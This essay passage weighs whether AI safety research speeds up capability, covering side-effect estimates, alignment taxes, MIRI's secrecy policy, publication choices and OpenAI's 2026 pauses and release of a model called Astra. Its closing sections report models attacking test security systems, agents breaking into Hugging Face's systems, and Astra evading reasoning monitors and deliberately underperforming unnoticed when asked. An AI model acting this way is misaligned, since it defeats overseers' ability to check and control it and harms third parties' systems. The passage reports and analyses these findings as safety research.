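Soares's rule favours research on decision theory and self-trust over the self-checking project. He is more positive about such theoretical work, even where it might advance capability, because it makes progress on the serial part of the problem. He also thinks the people who do it are more likely to keep dangerous results to themselves, and that other AI researchers are less likely to notice those results. He admits that if unusual research does bring powerful AI forward, it is more likely to do so by a lot, whereas somebody else would probably have had a more conventional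 idea within months or a few years. This drawback applies to a complete method of self-trust, which would be extremely unusual. Soares has spent years on this kind of theory, so it isn't surprising that his rule favours it.

### How large are the side effects?

Six months is a lot for one project. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by an AI safety company, argues that people tend to underestimate such effects, and that anyone who wants to advance capability for the sake of alignment should need an overwhelming case. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, one participant replied that the argument needed numbers and estimated the side effects of safety research with three factors:

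- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers. The commenter used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capability if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capability directly. The guess was 10%.
- C is how much worse it is to speed up capability by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The guess was 10.

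In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. If they all worked on capability instead, they would add about A months of capability progress. Because they aren't trying to advance capability, they add only A × B months, and each month of capability progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm is therefore A × B × C times the benefit. With the commenter's figures, that is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 1%, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 10%.

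The answer depends most on B. The commenter thought that many safety researchers would put it nearer 100%, and would say that good alignment work speeds up capability ten times as much as ordinary capability work does. Keeping C at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit is:

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 10% | 1% | 10% |
| B = 100% | 10% | 100% |
| B = 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

At the top of the table, a researcher could almost ignore side effects when choosing between safety projects. At the bottom, safety research would do at least as much harm as good.

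C matters just as much in the arithmetic, and Soares's argument is in effect a reason to make it much larger. The commenter set C at 10, assuming that safety research was about a tenth of the world's useful preparation for AI, and expected C to rise as more people prepared. An estimate from early 2023 may therefore be too low for 2026. But the commenter also thought research accounted for less than 30% of what speeds AI up, with the rest coming from better chips, experience with products and other things. That lowered the final estimate to about 1%.

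The formula also works for a single project. Suppose the self-checking team makes up 1% of all safety researchers. In a year, it adds about 3.7 days of safety progress. If A is 10%, the team is 0.1% of all AI researchers. If B is also 10%, the team brings capability forward by 0.01% of a year, or about 53 minutes. Multiplying that by C gives a loss equal to about nine hours of safety progress, a tenth of the benefit.

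Both figures, an hour and six months, could be right, because the 53 minutes is an average and a few projects might account for nearly all of it. If one project in 5,000 brought powerful AI forward by six months and the others had no effect, the average would be the same. The team therefore needs to know whether its project might be one of the rare ones. A general method that let a system verify its own changes might be, but an improvement in how agents report their work probably isn't.

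Avoiding side effects also holds back safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest, where extra people are less useful. The commenter guessed that this would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting back all topics evenly. The commenter also thought that when people call a safety project harmful, they often just mean that it won't improve safety. A project that won't improve safety isn't worth doing, whatever its effect on capability.

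### Do small advances grow?

Conjecture also argues that small advances compound. If progress is exponential, a little more now could lead to a lot more later and bring disaster much closer.

The argument is right that a small capability gain today can grow into a large one, but it doesn't follow that danger arrives much sooner. Suppose capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 1,024 times today's level, which is ten years away. A discovery that raises capability by 10% today saves the roughly 50 days the field would have needed to make that gain. Ten years later the extra capability is more than 100 times today's total, but the dangerous level still arrives only 50 days early. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level reached so far, a discovery brings the dangerous level forward only by the time it saves at the start. Other commenters made this point, and one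 noted that the "small" increase in the post's graph was about a full doubling of capability.

The delay might even shrink, because AI progress also depends on building chip factories and training engineers, which a clever idea speeds up only partly. One participant thought that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. Holding ideas back can also create an overhang, a gap between what existing systems could do and what people have got them to do, which developers may later close very quickly. If years close to the arrival of dangerous AI are twice as valuable for safety work as years now, then losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even.

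If the self-checking project's six months fell to three in this way, Soares's chains would finish just in time. But his model counts later years no more than earlier ones, because a chain needs 25 years, whenever they come.

Some evidence counts against the idea that progress slows after a large advance. A participant from the research group AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on past technologies, including AI, which found no sign that a large advance changed the rate of later progress. The data set was small and the analysis wasn't rigorous.

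The participant who proposed the overhang argument thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture, in its reply, put the change at about GPT-2. By 2023, both wanted AI to advance more slowly, but they disagreed about whether avoiding side effects from safety research was a sensible way to slow it down.

### Methods that developers want to adopt

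Developers might also adopt a safety method because it improves capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, argues that there is too much money in AI for developers to stop making it more powerful, so safety methods that only cost money will lose out to the alternatives. The ideal technique would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve performance so much that every developer had to use it to keep up.

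On this view, the extra 2% of jobs completed is one of the best things about the self-checking project, because even a company that doesn't care about safety would have a reason to adopt a method that got more invoices paid. Such a company might ignore a method that only reduced false reports and made its agent slightly slower.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls such methods alignment windfalls, the opposite of alignment taxes. It measures both by their effect on a company's profits over the next three to twelve months. Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so researchers can change what companies do just by finding a windfall and telling people about it. But because the measure covers only those months, a method can count as a windfall for the company even if it harms everyone else later.

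The 2024 post reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% rejected the claim that people shouldn't do alignment research if it has some chance of advancing capability, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work. The survey is good evidence that the strict rule is unpopular in the field, but weak evidence that the rule is wrong, because many respondents would have to change what they work on if it were right.

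One commenter on the post questioned whether the safety part of such techniques is what improves performance. RLHF, for example, rewards answers for being both helpful and harmless, and rewarding only helpfulness might make a model more capable still. Suppose an untrained model scores 60 on a test of usefulness, one trained for both qualities scores 75 and one trained only to be helpful scores 78. The tax on the model trained for both is −15 when measured against the untrained model but 3 when measured against the helpful-only model, which a developer who cared only about usefulness would choose. To show that self-checking has a negative tax, the team would have to compare it with the best use of the same money and time rather than with doing nothing.

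Another commenter distinguished three things that people may mean by the tax. The first is how much harder it is to build the easiest safe version of a transformative AI (one that would change the world) than the easiest dangerous version. The second is how much harder a safe version is to build, on average, than whatever version people are likely to build. The third is how much less useful alignment work makes AI. The third can be negative while the other two are large and positive. For example, self-checking might make every office agent better and become popular with companies, while safe transformative AI still needs ten more years of research than dangerous AI.

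The post replied that a technique could be powerful enough to change all three. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the company AE Studio, suggested that one such technique might be to design agents whose goals include those of other agents. Many social skills may require this, so it might make an agent both more considerate and more capable. This is only a hypothesis so far, and an agent that understands other people's goals could use that understanding to manipulate them.

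The adoption argument is strongest for protections that developers would otherwise leave out and can't easily separate from the performance gain. It's much weaker for a method that improves performance a lot and safety only a little, because developers would adopt it just as eagerly.

### Improving the abilities that alignment needs

Some researchers now want to raise certain capabilities on purpose. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that people will find it increasingly hard to avoid handing decisions to AI as it improves, and that once systems are capable enough, people won't be able to control them by other means. One of the main strategies is therefore to let trusted AI systems take over managing AI risk, including designing their own successors. The safest time to do this would be soon after AI becomes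 able to automate safety research, before it becomes much more capable.

Researchers have a reason to bring forward the date when AI can automate safety research. Suppose that date is 24 months away and AI will be able to overpower human control in 36 months, which leaves a gap of 12 months. A project that brings the first date forward by six months and the second by two widens the gap to 16 months. If it instead brings the second forward by eight months, the gap shrinks to 10.

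People most often propose improving conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, as in philosophy. The benchmark results described earlier suggest that models are weaker at judging such arguments than at working out what existing theories of decision-making recommend. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses another reason to care about conceptual reasoning, which is John Wentworth's argument that the most likely route to disaster is "AI slop", in this case safety research that looks good but is wrong, rather than AI systems that scheme against people. If he is right, capability and alignment researchers both want AI that makes fewer subtle mistakes.

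Wei Dai has suggested that AI systems with better strategic reasoning might realise that improving themselves quickly is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He points out that this only works if the systems are already aligned, because an AI with bad goals could use the same skill to take power.

The main objection, set out in another 2026 post, is that the same weaknesses in AI systems hold back both alignment and capability research. The systems form poor judgements, struggle with vague problems and become unreliable when nothing can confirm their answers. Fixing any of these weaknesses would also help a company build a more powerful model. It may also be hard to improve one narrow ability by itself. For example, asking a model to "think step by step", which once looked like a simple way to get better answers, helped with many kinds of task and inspired new ways of training models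 to reason. The objector would be more open to the idea if someone could show that a method had improved a language model at one narrow skill without improving its other skills.

The objector also doubts that a lack of ability is what keeps people from handing safety research over to AI. Companies will probably make models better at reasoning whatever safety researchers do, but people will still need a reason to trust those models, which can already be dishonest or tell users what they want to hear. If trust is what's missing, researchers could work on it directly, with less risk of speeding up the rest of AI development. Losing time would also hurt strategies that need time more than they need better AI, such as campaigning for an international pause or developing technology to check how countries use their computing power.

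Even a few safety researchers could have a large effect on AI progress if conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and also helps capability research. Supporters of work on conceptual reasoning say it is quite easy to improve because companies have neglected it, but they sometimes also say that safety researchers are too few to affect AI's overall progress. They can reconcile these claims only by arguing that better conceptual reasoning helps alignment much more than capability, which they would need to show in any case.

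Better reasoning could make alignment worse. One participant in a related discussion, who was torn about the idea, worried that agents may be more likely to discover that their goals differ from what people want if they think more carefully about those goals.

The self-checking project is easier to justify than a general project on reasoning. People who hand safety research to AI will need reports they can trust, and the project improves those reports much more than it improves the agent's other work. Because the project is partly about trust, the objector might well approve of it. A project to make agents better at all research with uncertain answers would be much harder to justify.

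Researchers can also use AI's existing abilities without increasing them. Some people expect AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and say that almost nobody is building the tools to turn large amounts of computing into mathematics that helps safety. Building those tools could speed up safety research while adding less to the models' own abilities.

### Who will use the result?

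Andrew Critch, who has worked on existential risk for well over a decade, argues that a project's effects depend on who uses the result and what for. He says that no area of technical AI research, including safety and alignment, is safe in itself. All the rules so far instead treat a project's effects as properties of the project itself.

Three of Critch's examples are methods that most people would count as safety research. An AI that does what its user intends can help the user build dangerous AI. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help developers work faster. A truthful AI will give truthful answers to someone building something dangerous. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them to improve their products and their own programming tools. He doesn't conclude that such work is bad, and he thinks developing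 AI sooner can sometimes make people safer, for example if it leaves less spare computing power for a later system to exploit suddenly.

A cautious company might use self-checking to find the jobs its agent can't do honestly and leave those to people, but a less cautious one might see the better reports and dismiss the people who used to check them. Then 5% of reports would still contain a false claim, and nobody would be looking for it. If the staff had been catching nine out of ten false claims, only 2% of reports would have misled anyone before, so the company would be worse off with the safer agent.

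This makes the other rules harder to use, because a team can measure its method's effect on a benchmark more easily than it can predict what a competitor will do. Critch says he knows of no simple solution. Researchers have to think through how people around them will use an idea, and they shouldn't assume it is safe because it is called "safety" work. His warning is persuasive, but not all research is equally risky. For example, a tool that detects dishonest reports is harder to misuse than one that makes every agent better at planning.

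In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026), the computer scientist Jeff Clune defends work that affects capability far more than anything the self-checking team has in mind. He recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to develop self-improving AI, and he discloses his financial interest in the answer. He also says he takes the risks very seriously and has lost sleep over them.

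His first reason is that the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks. Superintelligent AI could cure diseases, end poverty and reduce the damage people do to nature. Delay would postpone these benefits, a harm that Soares's model leaves out. But even if AI is worth building, it may be better to wait. About 60 million people die each year, and 1% of the world's population is about 80 million. So even if AI could prevent every death, waiting a year would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. People disagree about whether a year's delay would lower the risk by that much. One commenter on Conjecture's post thought that war, bioweapons and social unrest might be more dangerous than AI, which would be a reason to hurry.

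Clune also believes that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that those who care about safety should therefore be among them. If he is right, refusing to take part wouldn't prevent it. But as with RLHF, timing still matters, and a new company with talented researchers may bring self-improving AI sooner. His argument depends on the company improving safety enough to outweigh this acceleration, and he doesn't estimate either effect.

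Clune's last reason is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have worked on systems that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in leading models, so that developers can understand and repair them. Of his reasons, this one bears most directly on the choice of research, because it describes something useful that other people could test. His examples, which date from 2024 and 2025, also show that researchers can build such tools without first building an AI that improves itself. A team persuaded by this reason could work on finding failures without pursuing the rest of the programme.

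### Questions to ask of a proposed project

Several of the questions below are adapted from a questionnaire for researchers in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. The others come from the disagreements above.

1. If the project worked perfectly, how much would it lower the chance of serious harm? If hardly at all, there is no need to argue about its side effects.
2. How much of that improvement would come anyway as models became more capable? The self-checking team should count 14 points, not 15.
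3. What general abilities could someone improve with the method if they tried? Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasoning, planning, research and recursive self-improvement among the warning signs.
4. Could this be one of the rare projects that brings powerful AI forward by months? The team should ask someone with no stake in it to describe how that might happen.
5. Does the project shorten a chain of work that has to happen in order, or does it do work that more people could do later?
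6. Would developers adopt the method without a law that required it? Hendrycks and Mazeika count it against an approach if it gives up a lot of capability or profit, because competition will push it aside. They also count large capability gains against it, so the projects that do best on their questionnaire cost developers little and add little to what AI can do.
7. Who would use the result first, and which human checks might they remove because of it?
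8. What finding would make the team stop, or keep its results private? The team should write this down before it starts, because by the time it has a promising result it will have strong reasons to decide that the project was good all along.

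## Who should get the results, and when should a model be released?

A research team that finds something useful has to decide who should learn about it, and a developer that builds the finding into a model has to decide whether to release the model. Releasing a model is usually easier to undo than sharing a method, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't take back a method that other researchers have read about.

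### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research to itself. Nate Soares, then its executive director, and other staff explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Under the new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation of its kind to end its practice of publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce evidence about what happens when a group does this.

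MIRI began a programme in 2017 to find new foundations for AI. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's errors, and nobody understands the resulting systems well. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as widely but produce systems that people could understand and align. It didn't expect to match existing methods for speed or convenience. Still, a new and general way to build AI could easily improve AI capabilities as a side effect, so MIRI had to consider what other people might do with it.

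Soares thought the research might produce something like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and other uncertainty by storing a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a room is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres wide and between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long, its area must be between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres. The bounds are guaranteed, but calculating them takes more computation. Discovering interval arithmetic would not risk speeding up the calculations inside neural networks. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should share them as widely as possible.

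The results might instead be like probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms, even though probability theory alone can't sort pictures of cats and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who first worked out the odds in games of chance could hardly have predicted this. Soares thought it was much less clear that MIRI should publish an insight of this kind. He also thought it would be very hard to tell in advance where an insight might lead, and took this as a reason for caution and perhaps for very long delays.

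If a method of self-trust only let a system reject rewrites that would corrupt its goals, it would be like interval arithmetic, making the system safer but somewhat slower. If it also let the system approve many useful rewrites that it would otherwise have to refuse, it would be more like probability theory.

Soares added that this worry mattered less if deep learning was already close to producing artificial general intelligence, since a new theory would then have little time to influence capability research. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, so he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case. AI has since advanced a great deal without MIRI's theories, so this reason for secrecy is weaker for abstract work on agents than it was in 2018. It may be stronger for techniques that companies can apply to the networks they already have, such as scalable oversight.

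### The other reasons, and the costs

Soares also argued that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. They knew that an idea about alignment might turn out to help capability, and many of them shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. They reported thinking more freely at private retreats, where everyone knew the conversation would go no further. Under the new policy, a researcher could share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it. His argument seems plausible, but the evidence consisted of the researchers' own impressions. MIRI later remarked that small research retreats generally seem to produce unusually good conversations, so the retreats may have helped more than the secrecy did.

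Some of his reasons were more practical. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders takes time. Most of its ideas were also too rough to be much use to anyone else. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, but most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to express them in a few equations. Soares expected MIRI's ideas to become clearer in the same way, and saw little point in publishing the early versions.

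MIRI was cautious about publishing even before it had a policy on it. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, the market-based theory of reasoning, wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though the work involved no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with what she considered an even more extreme example, timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Soares quotes her but doesn't say what the checks involved. He notes that machine-learning researchers don't use either kind of theory, so the fears about these publications had not come true by 2018, though two harmless cases are weak evidence about the rare result that might matter.

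One unpublished result bears directly on self-trust. While working on the new programme, Soares found what he described as a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, in which an agent must approve a successor like itself. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in its review of 2018, and didn't mention it in its strategy update two years after the announcement. Soares never said that the result was dangerous, and he may have thought other work was more important. Either way, other researchers couldn't check the solution or build on it, and Demski and colleagues still relied on strong assumptions to prove their own tiling theorem in 2025.

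Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas.
- MIRI would get less criticism and fewer suggestions from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether its work was worth funding.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

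He planned to work hard on recruitment. He wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, because people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work and didn't seem to gain much from them. He expected the other drawbacks to affect MIRI fully, but thought its research would still go faster overall.

### What became of the private research

The policy allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a researcher joining MIRI said they had agreed with the organisation that a new research agenda could be public. A commenter took the policy to mean that people could publish a project without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public.

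Even so, MIRI kept more of its research private than Scott Garrabrant, who led its work on the theory of agents, had expected. He had predicted how much progress the published work would show in 2018, and it fell short in three of five areas. MIRI pointed to the larger private share and warned readers not to treat his ratings as a measure of its overall progress. It also stopped making such predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell how well MIRI's private research was going.

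MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) quotes Soares as saying that the main programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out poorly, the problem was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, but it did publish some, including Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for describing agents and their surroundings.

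By 2024, MIRI had decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down, and the public had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee said that, in his personal view, a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had led to "(essentially) nothing". Those dates don't quite match the programme that began in 2017, so he may have meant something else. By autumn 2026, MIRI was publishing policy memos and giving away a thousand copies of a book about the danger of superintelligent AI.

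Clark had hoped for evidence about secrecy, but the policy didn't produce much. We can't say it kept a dangerous method out of the wrong hands, because the programme seems not to have produced a working method. The failed work may contain ideas that would help capability, and if so, MIRI was right to keep them private. But the secrecy also keeps other researchers from learning from the failure. Soares was unsure why the programme had failed, and an outside critic might have been able to tell him, perhaps before MIRI had spent three years on it.

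### The case for openness

The story of Faraday and Maxwell is also a good argument for publishing rough ideas. Maxwell worked out his equations by reading Faraday, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept his results private until he could state them clearly. The person best able to finish an idea often works somewhere else, and may not yet be born when the idea first occurs.

Publishing also exposes mistakes. A mistake in a safety technique can do a lot of damage, because a developer may rely on the technique to decide whether a model is safe to release. People inside a company may be slow to notice such a mistake if they helped invent the technique or are under pressure to release the model.

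If a safety method makes a company's agents more useful than its competitors' agents, the company has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Other developers can't adopt a technique they don't know about, so a method with a negative alignment tax could spread more slowly than one that only costs money. This weakens the argument that companies will adopt safety methods that also improve performance.

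The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this problem "safety hoarding". A company might withhold research because it wants customers to think of it as the only safe developer, or because it expects tougher laws that it could meet before its rivals. It might want to avoid questions about why it isn't using a safety technique that works but costs too much. It might also hesitate to publish a problem without a solution. The post acknowledges that parts of it are speculative, and much of the unpublished work has more innocent explanations. Writing a good paper takes time, and a researcher may not think a small engineering improvement deserves one.

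Whatever the motive, secrecy can slow safety research. Several companies may pay separate teams to solve the same problem. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies have already done, so they may repeat that work, or neglect an obvious question because they assume someone is working on it. A possible advantage, mentioned in the post, is that a company that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to employ its own safety researchers, who may understand the methods better and use them more carefully.

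The evidence about current practice is mostly anecdotal. The post quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said it did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that colleagues might find publishing harder than he did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled meeting resistance when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and had to persuade several staff members. A researcher at Anthropic said staff there were generally very free to publish, though teams weighed the value of a paper against the work of writing it.

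Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice about crash data. The post describes an April 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry. They found that interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their companies, not something to share for the public good.

A safety technique that also raises capability gives a company two possible reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell which applies. The company may sincerely want to avoid helping everyone build more powerful AI, or it may want the extra capability for itself. In either case it can say, perhaps correctly, that the research is dual-use. A simple check is whether the company uses the technique to make its own models more capable. If it does, secrecy has slowed its competitors without holding back the most advanced model, and safety depends mostly on the company keeping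 its promise to be careful.

### Between publication and secrecy

A team can delay publishing its results. Soares pointed out that waiting gives people time to work out where an idea might lead, but leaves others less time to build on it and makes independent discovery more likely. If there is a 5% chance each month that another group will find and publish the same method, the chance that this happens is about 26% within six months and about 71% within two years. A long delay therefore makes it likely that another group will repeat the work and publish first.

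A delay is most useful if someone uses the time. When researchers find a security flaw, holding back the details lets engineers repair it first. The team that trained agents to check their own reports could spend six months testing whether the same training makes agents better at planning. If it did nothing in that time, other companies would get both the safety benefit and the capability gain six months later, and the gap between the two would be much the same.

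A team can also share its results with chosen groups. Soares mentioned other private safety groups, as well as organisations strongly committed to security and the common good. Others have suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to advance capability. Such a promise is hard to enforce, since people take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the post on closed-door research said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway. The network would also favour researchers its members already knew, and a critic who could find a mistake in the results might not be one of them.

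Companies might find it easier to share results through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, is meant to play this role. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and new capabilities specific to the most advanced AI. From what the companies have made public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with these dangers. A company could warn its rivals that models had learned to act on their own in a worrying way, but not tell them how it had stopped its own model from doing so. The post suggests other arrangements, including independent audits in which the auditors see all of a company's safety research but must keep it confidential.

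An intermediary would still have to judge whether a technique was more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and it might not be better at this than MIRI was. Its main advantage is that it wouldn't profit from keeping the technique secret.

A team may also be able to publish part of a result. The self-checking team could release its test for false reports but share the training method only through an intermediary. This would make the problem public, let any company find out how often its agents mislead their users, and let other researchers look for their own solutions. The team still couldn't fully control how the test was used, because a developer could use it as a reward in training and might end up with agents that had only learned to pass it.

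Publishing everything still looks better than secrecy for a technique as narrow as self-checking. Its effect on capability is small, others would probably find it soon, and companies that never hear about it will go on using agents that make false reports. The case for secrecy is strongest for a general method that would let systems judge and approve changes to themselves. Even then, the inventors should probably show it to a few outside critics, because inventors are the people most likely to be wrong about whether their method works.

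### How a safeguard can lead to release

Most large AI companies have written policies about when a model is too dangerous to develop further or to release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early examples and finds that they all set conditions for stopping if the company's protections are too weak for the risks. Under such a policy, a company can release a dangerous model if it improves its safeguards enough.

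Suppose releasing a certain model without safeguards would cause an expected £100 million of harm a year, and the developer won't accept more than £20 million. The developer doesn't release the model, so it harms nobody outside the company. Researchers then invent safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm from release falls to £10 million a year, so the developer releases the model. Each use is ten times safer than it would have been without the safeguards, but the total expected harm has risen from nothing to £10 million a year.

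This may well be a good outcome, since the model could be worth far more than £10 million to its users or could draw them away from a rival's model with no safeguards. The result is much worse if the developer has overestimated its safeguards, and such a mistake matters most when the safeguards are the reason for the release. If they prevent only 60% of the harm, the remaining harm totals £40 million, twice the limit.

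Engineers in other dangerous industries often have to write down why they believe a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the invoice agent, the developer might argue that the agent can't do serious harm because it has no access to payments above £1,000. A critic could then ask whether the agent might split a large payment into small ones, and the developer would have to answer or change the agent.

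*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy. Development includes training, so a developer might have to make its argument before it continues to train a model, even if no release is being considered. A model with access to tools and the internet can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

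### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a single task for a long time. Staff at OpenAI had limited access to the model, and it reportedly failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. The report attributes part of the danger to persistence, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It also improved the model's alignment over long tasks, started monitoring each task from start to finish and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

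Safety work first restricted the model and later allowed people to use it again. OpenAI took the episode as support for releasing models gradually and learning from each stage. People using the model did find failures that the tests had missed. But the tests were meant to catch such failures before anyone used the model, so the episode is equally a reason to distrust the tests.

In the same month, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. During the pause, it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on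 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place.

The effects were also mixed in this case, because the new requirements delayed the run but meeting them allowed OpenAI to go back to training a more capable model. If the protections worked as intended, the company lost a few weeks and could then continue more safely. That is a real improvement for someone who worries mainly about accidents during training, but a very small restraint for someone who worries mainly about the speed of AI development.

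### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in early August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

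OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that Astra met the threshold. In one test, the model built an attack that escaped from a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the system.

OpenAI wanted to prevent people from misusing Astra and to guard against harmful actions the model might take on its own. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added programs that look for signs of misuse. Other programs monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI decided that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement.

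Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced security features. OpenAI planned to later extend access to more people who defend computer systems. It also warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. These interruptions are an alignment tax, and OpenAI bears one too, because monitoring every task in which the model uses tools takes significant computing power.

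Safety work limited the release of Astra's hacking abilities but made it possible to release nearly everything else the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Without the new safeguards, OpenAI would have had to delay the public release or break the rules of its own framework. Some of the safety work may also have made Astra better at its tasks. OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning, and better grading can help a model learn almost anything.

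### How good was the evidence?

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths. But attackers can try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection that might catch attackers whom Astra fails to refuse. Still, judging by this estimate, a lot depends on those layers.

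The company also designed a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's true rate may still be above zero, because a model that never cheated in 100 tests could have a cheating rate of up to about 3%. A low rate would still matter, since a popular model carries out an enormous number of tasks.

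The most worrying finding is that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI uses programs to check that reasoning for bad intentions. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote and was less likely to include anything incriminating. It succeeded when OpenAI asked it to do badly on tests on purpose without being noticed, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in innocent-looking text, and stresses that it saw evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade.

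In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal company tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but it may also have left less evidence for the monitors to find. The test that gave the models an opportunity to cheat is more convincing on this point, because it measured what they tried to do.

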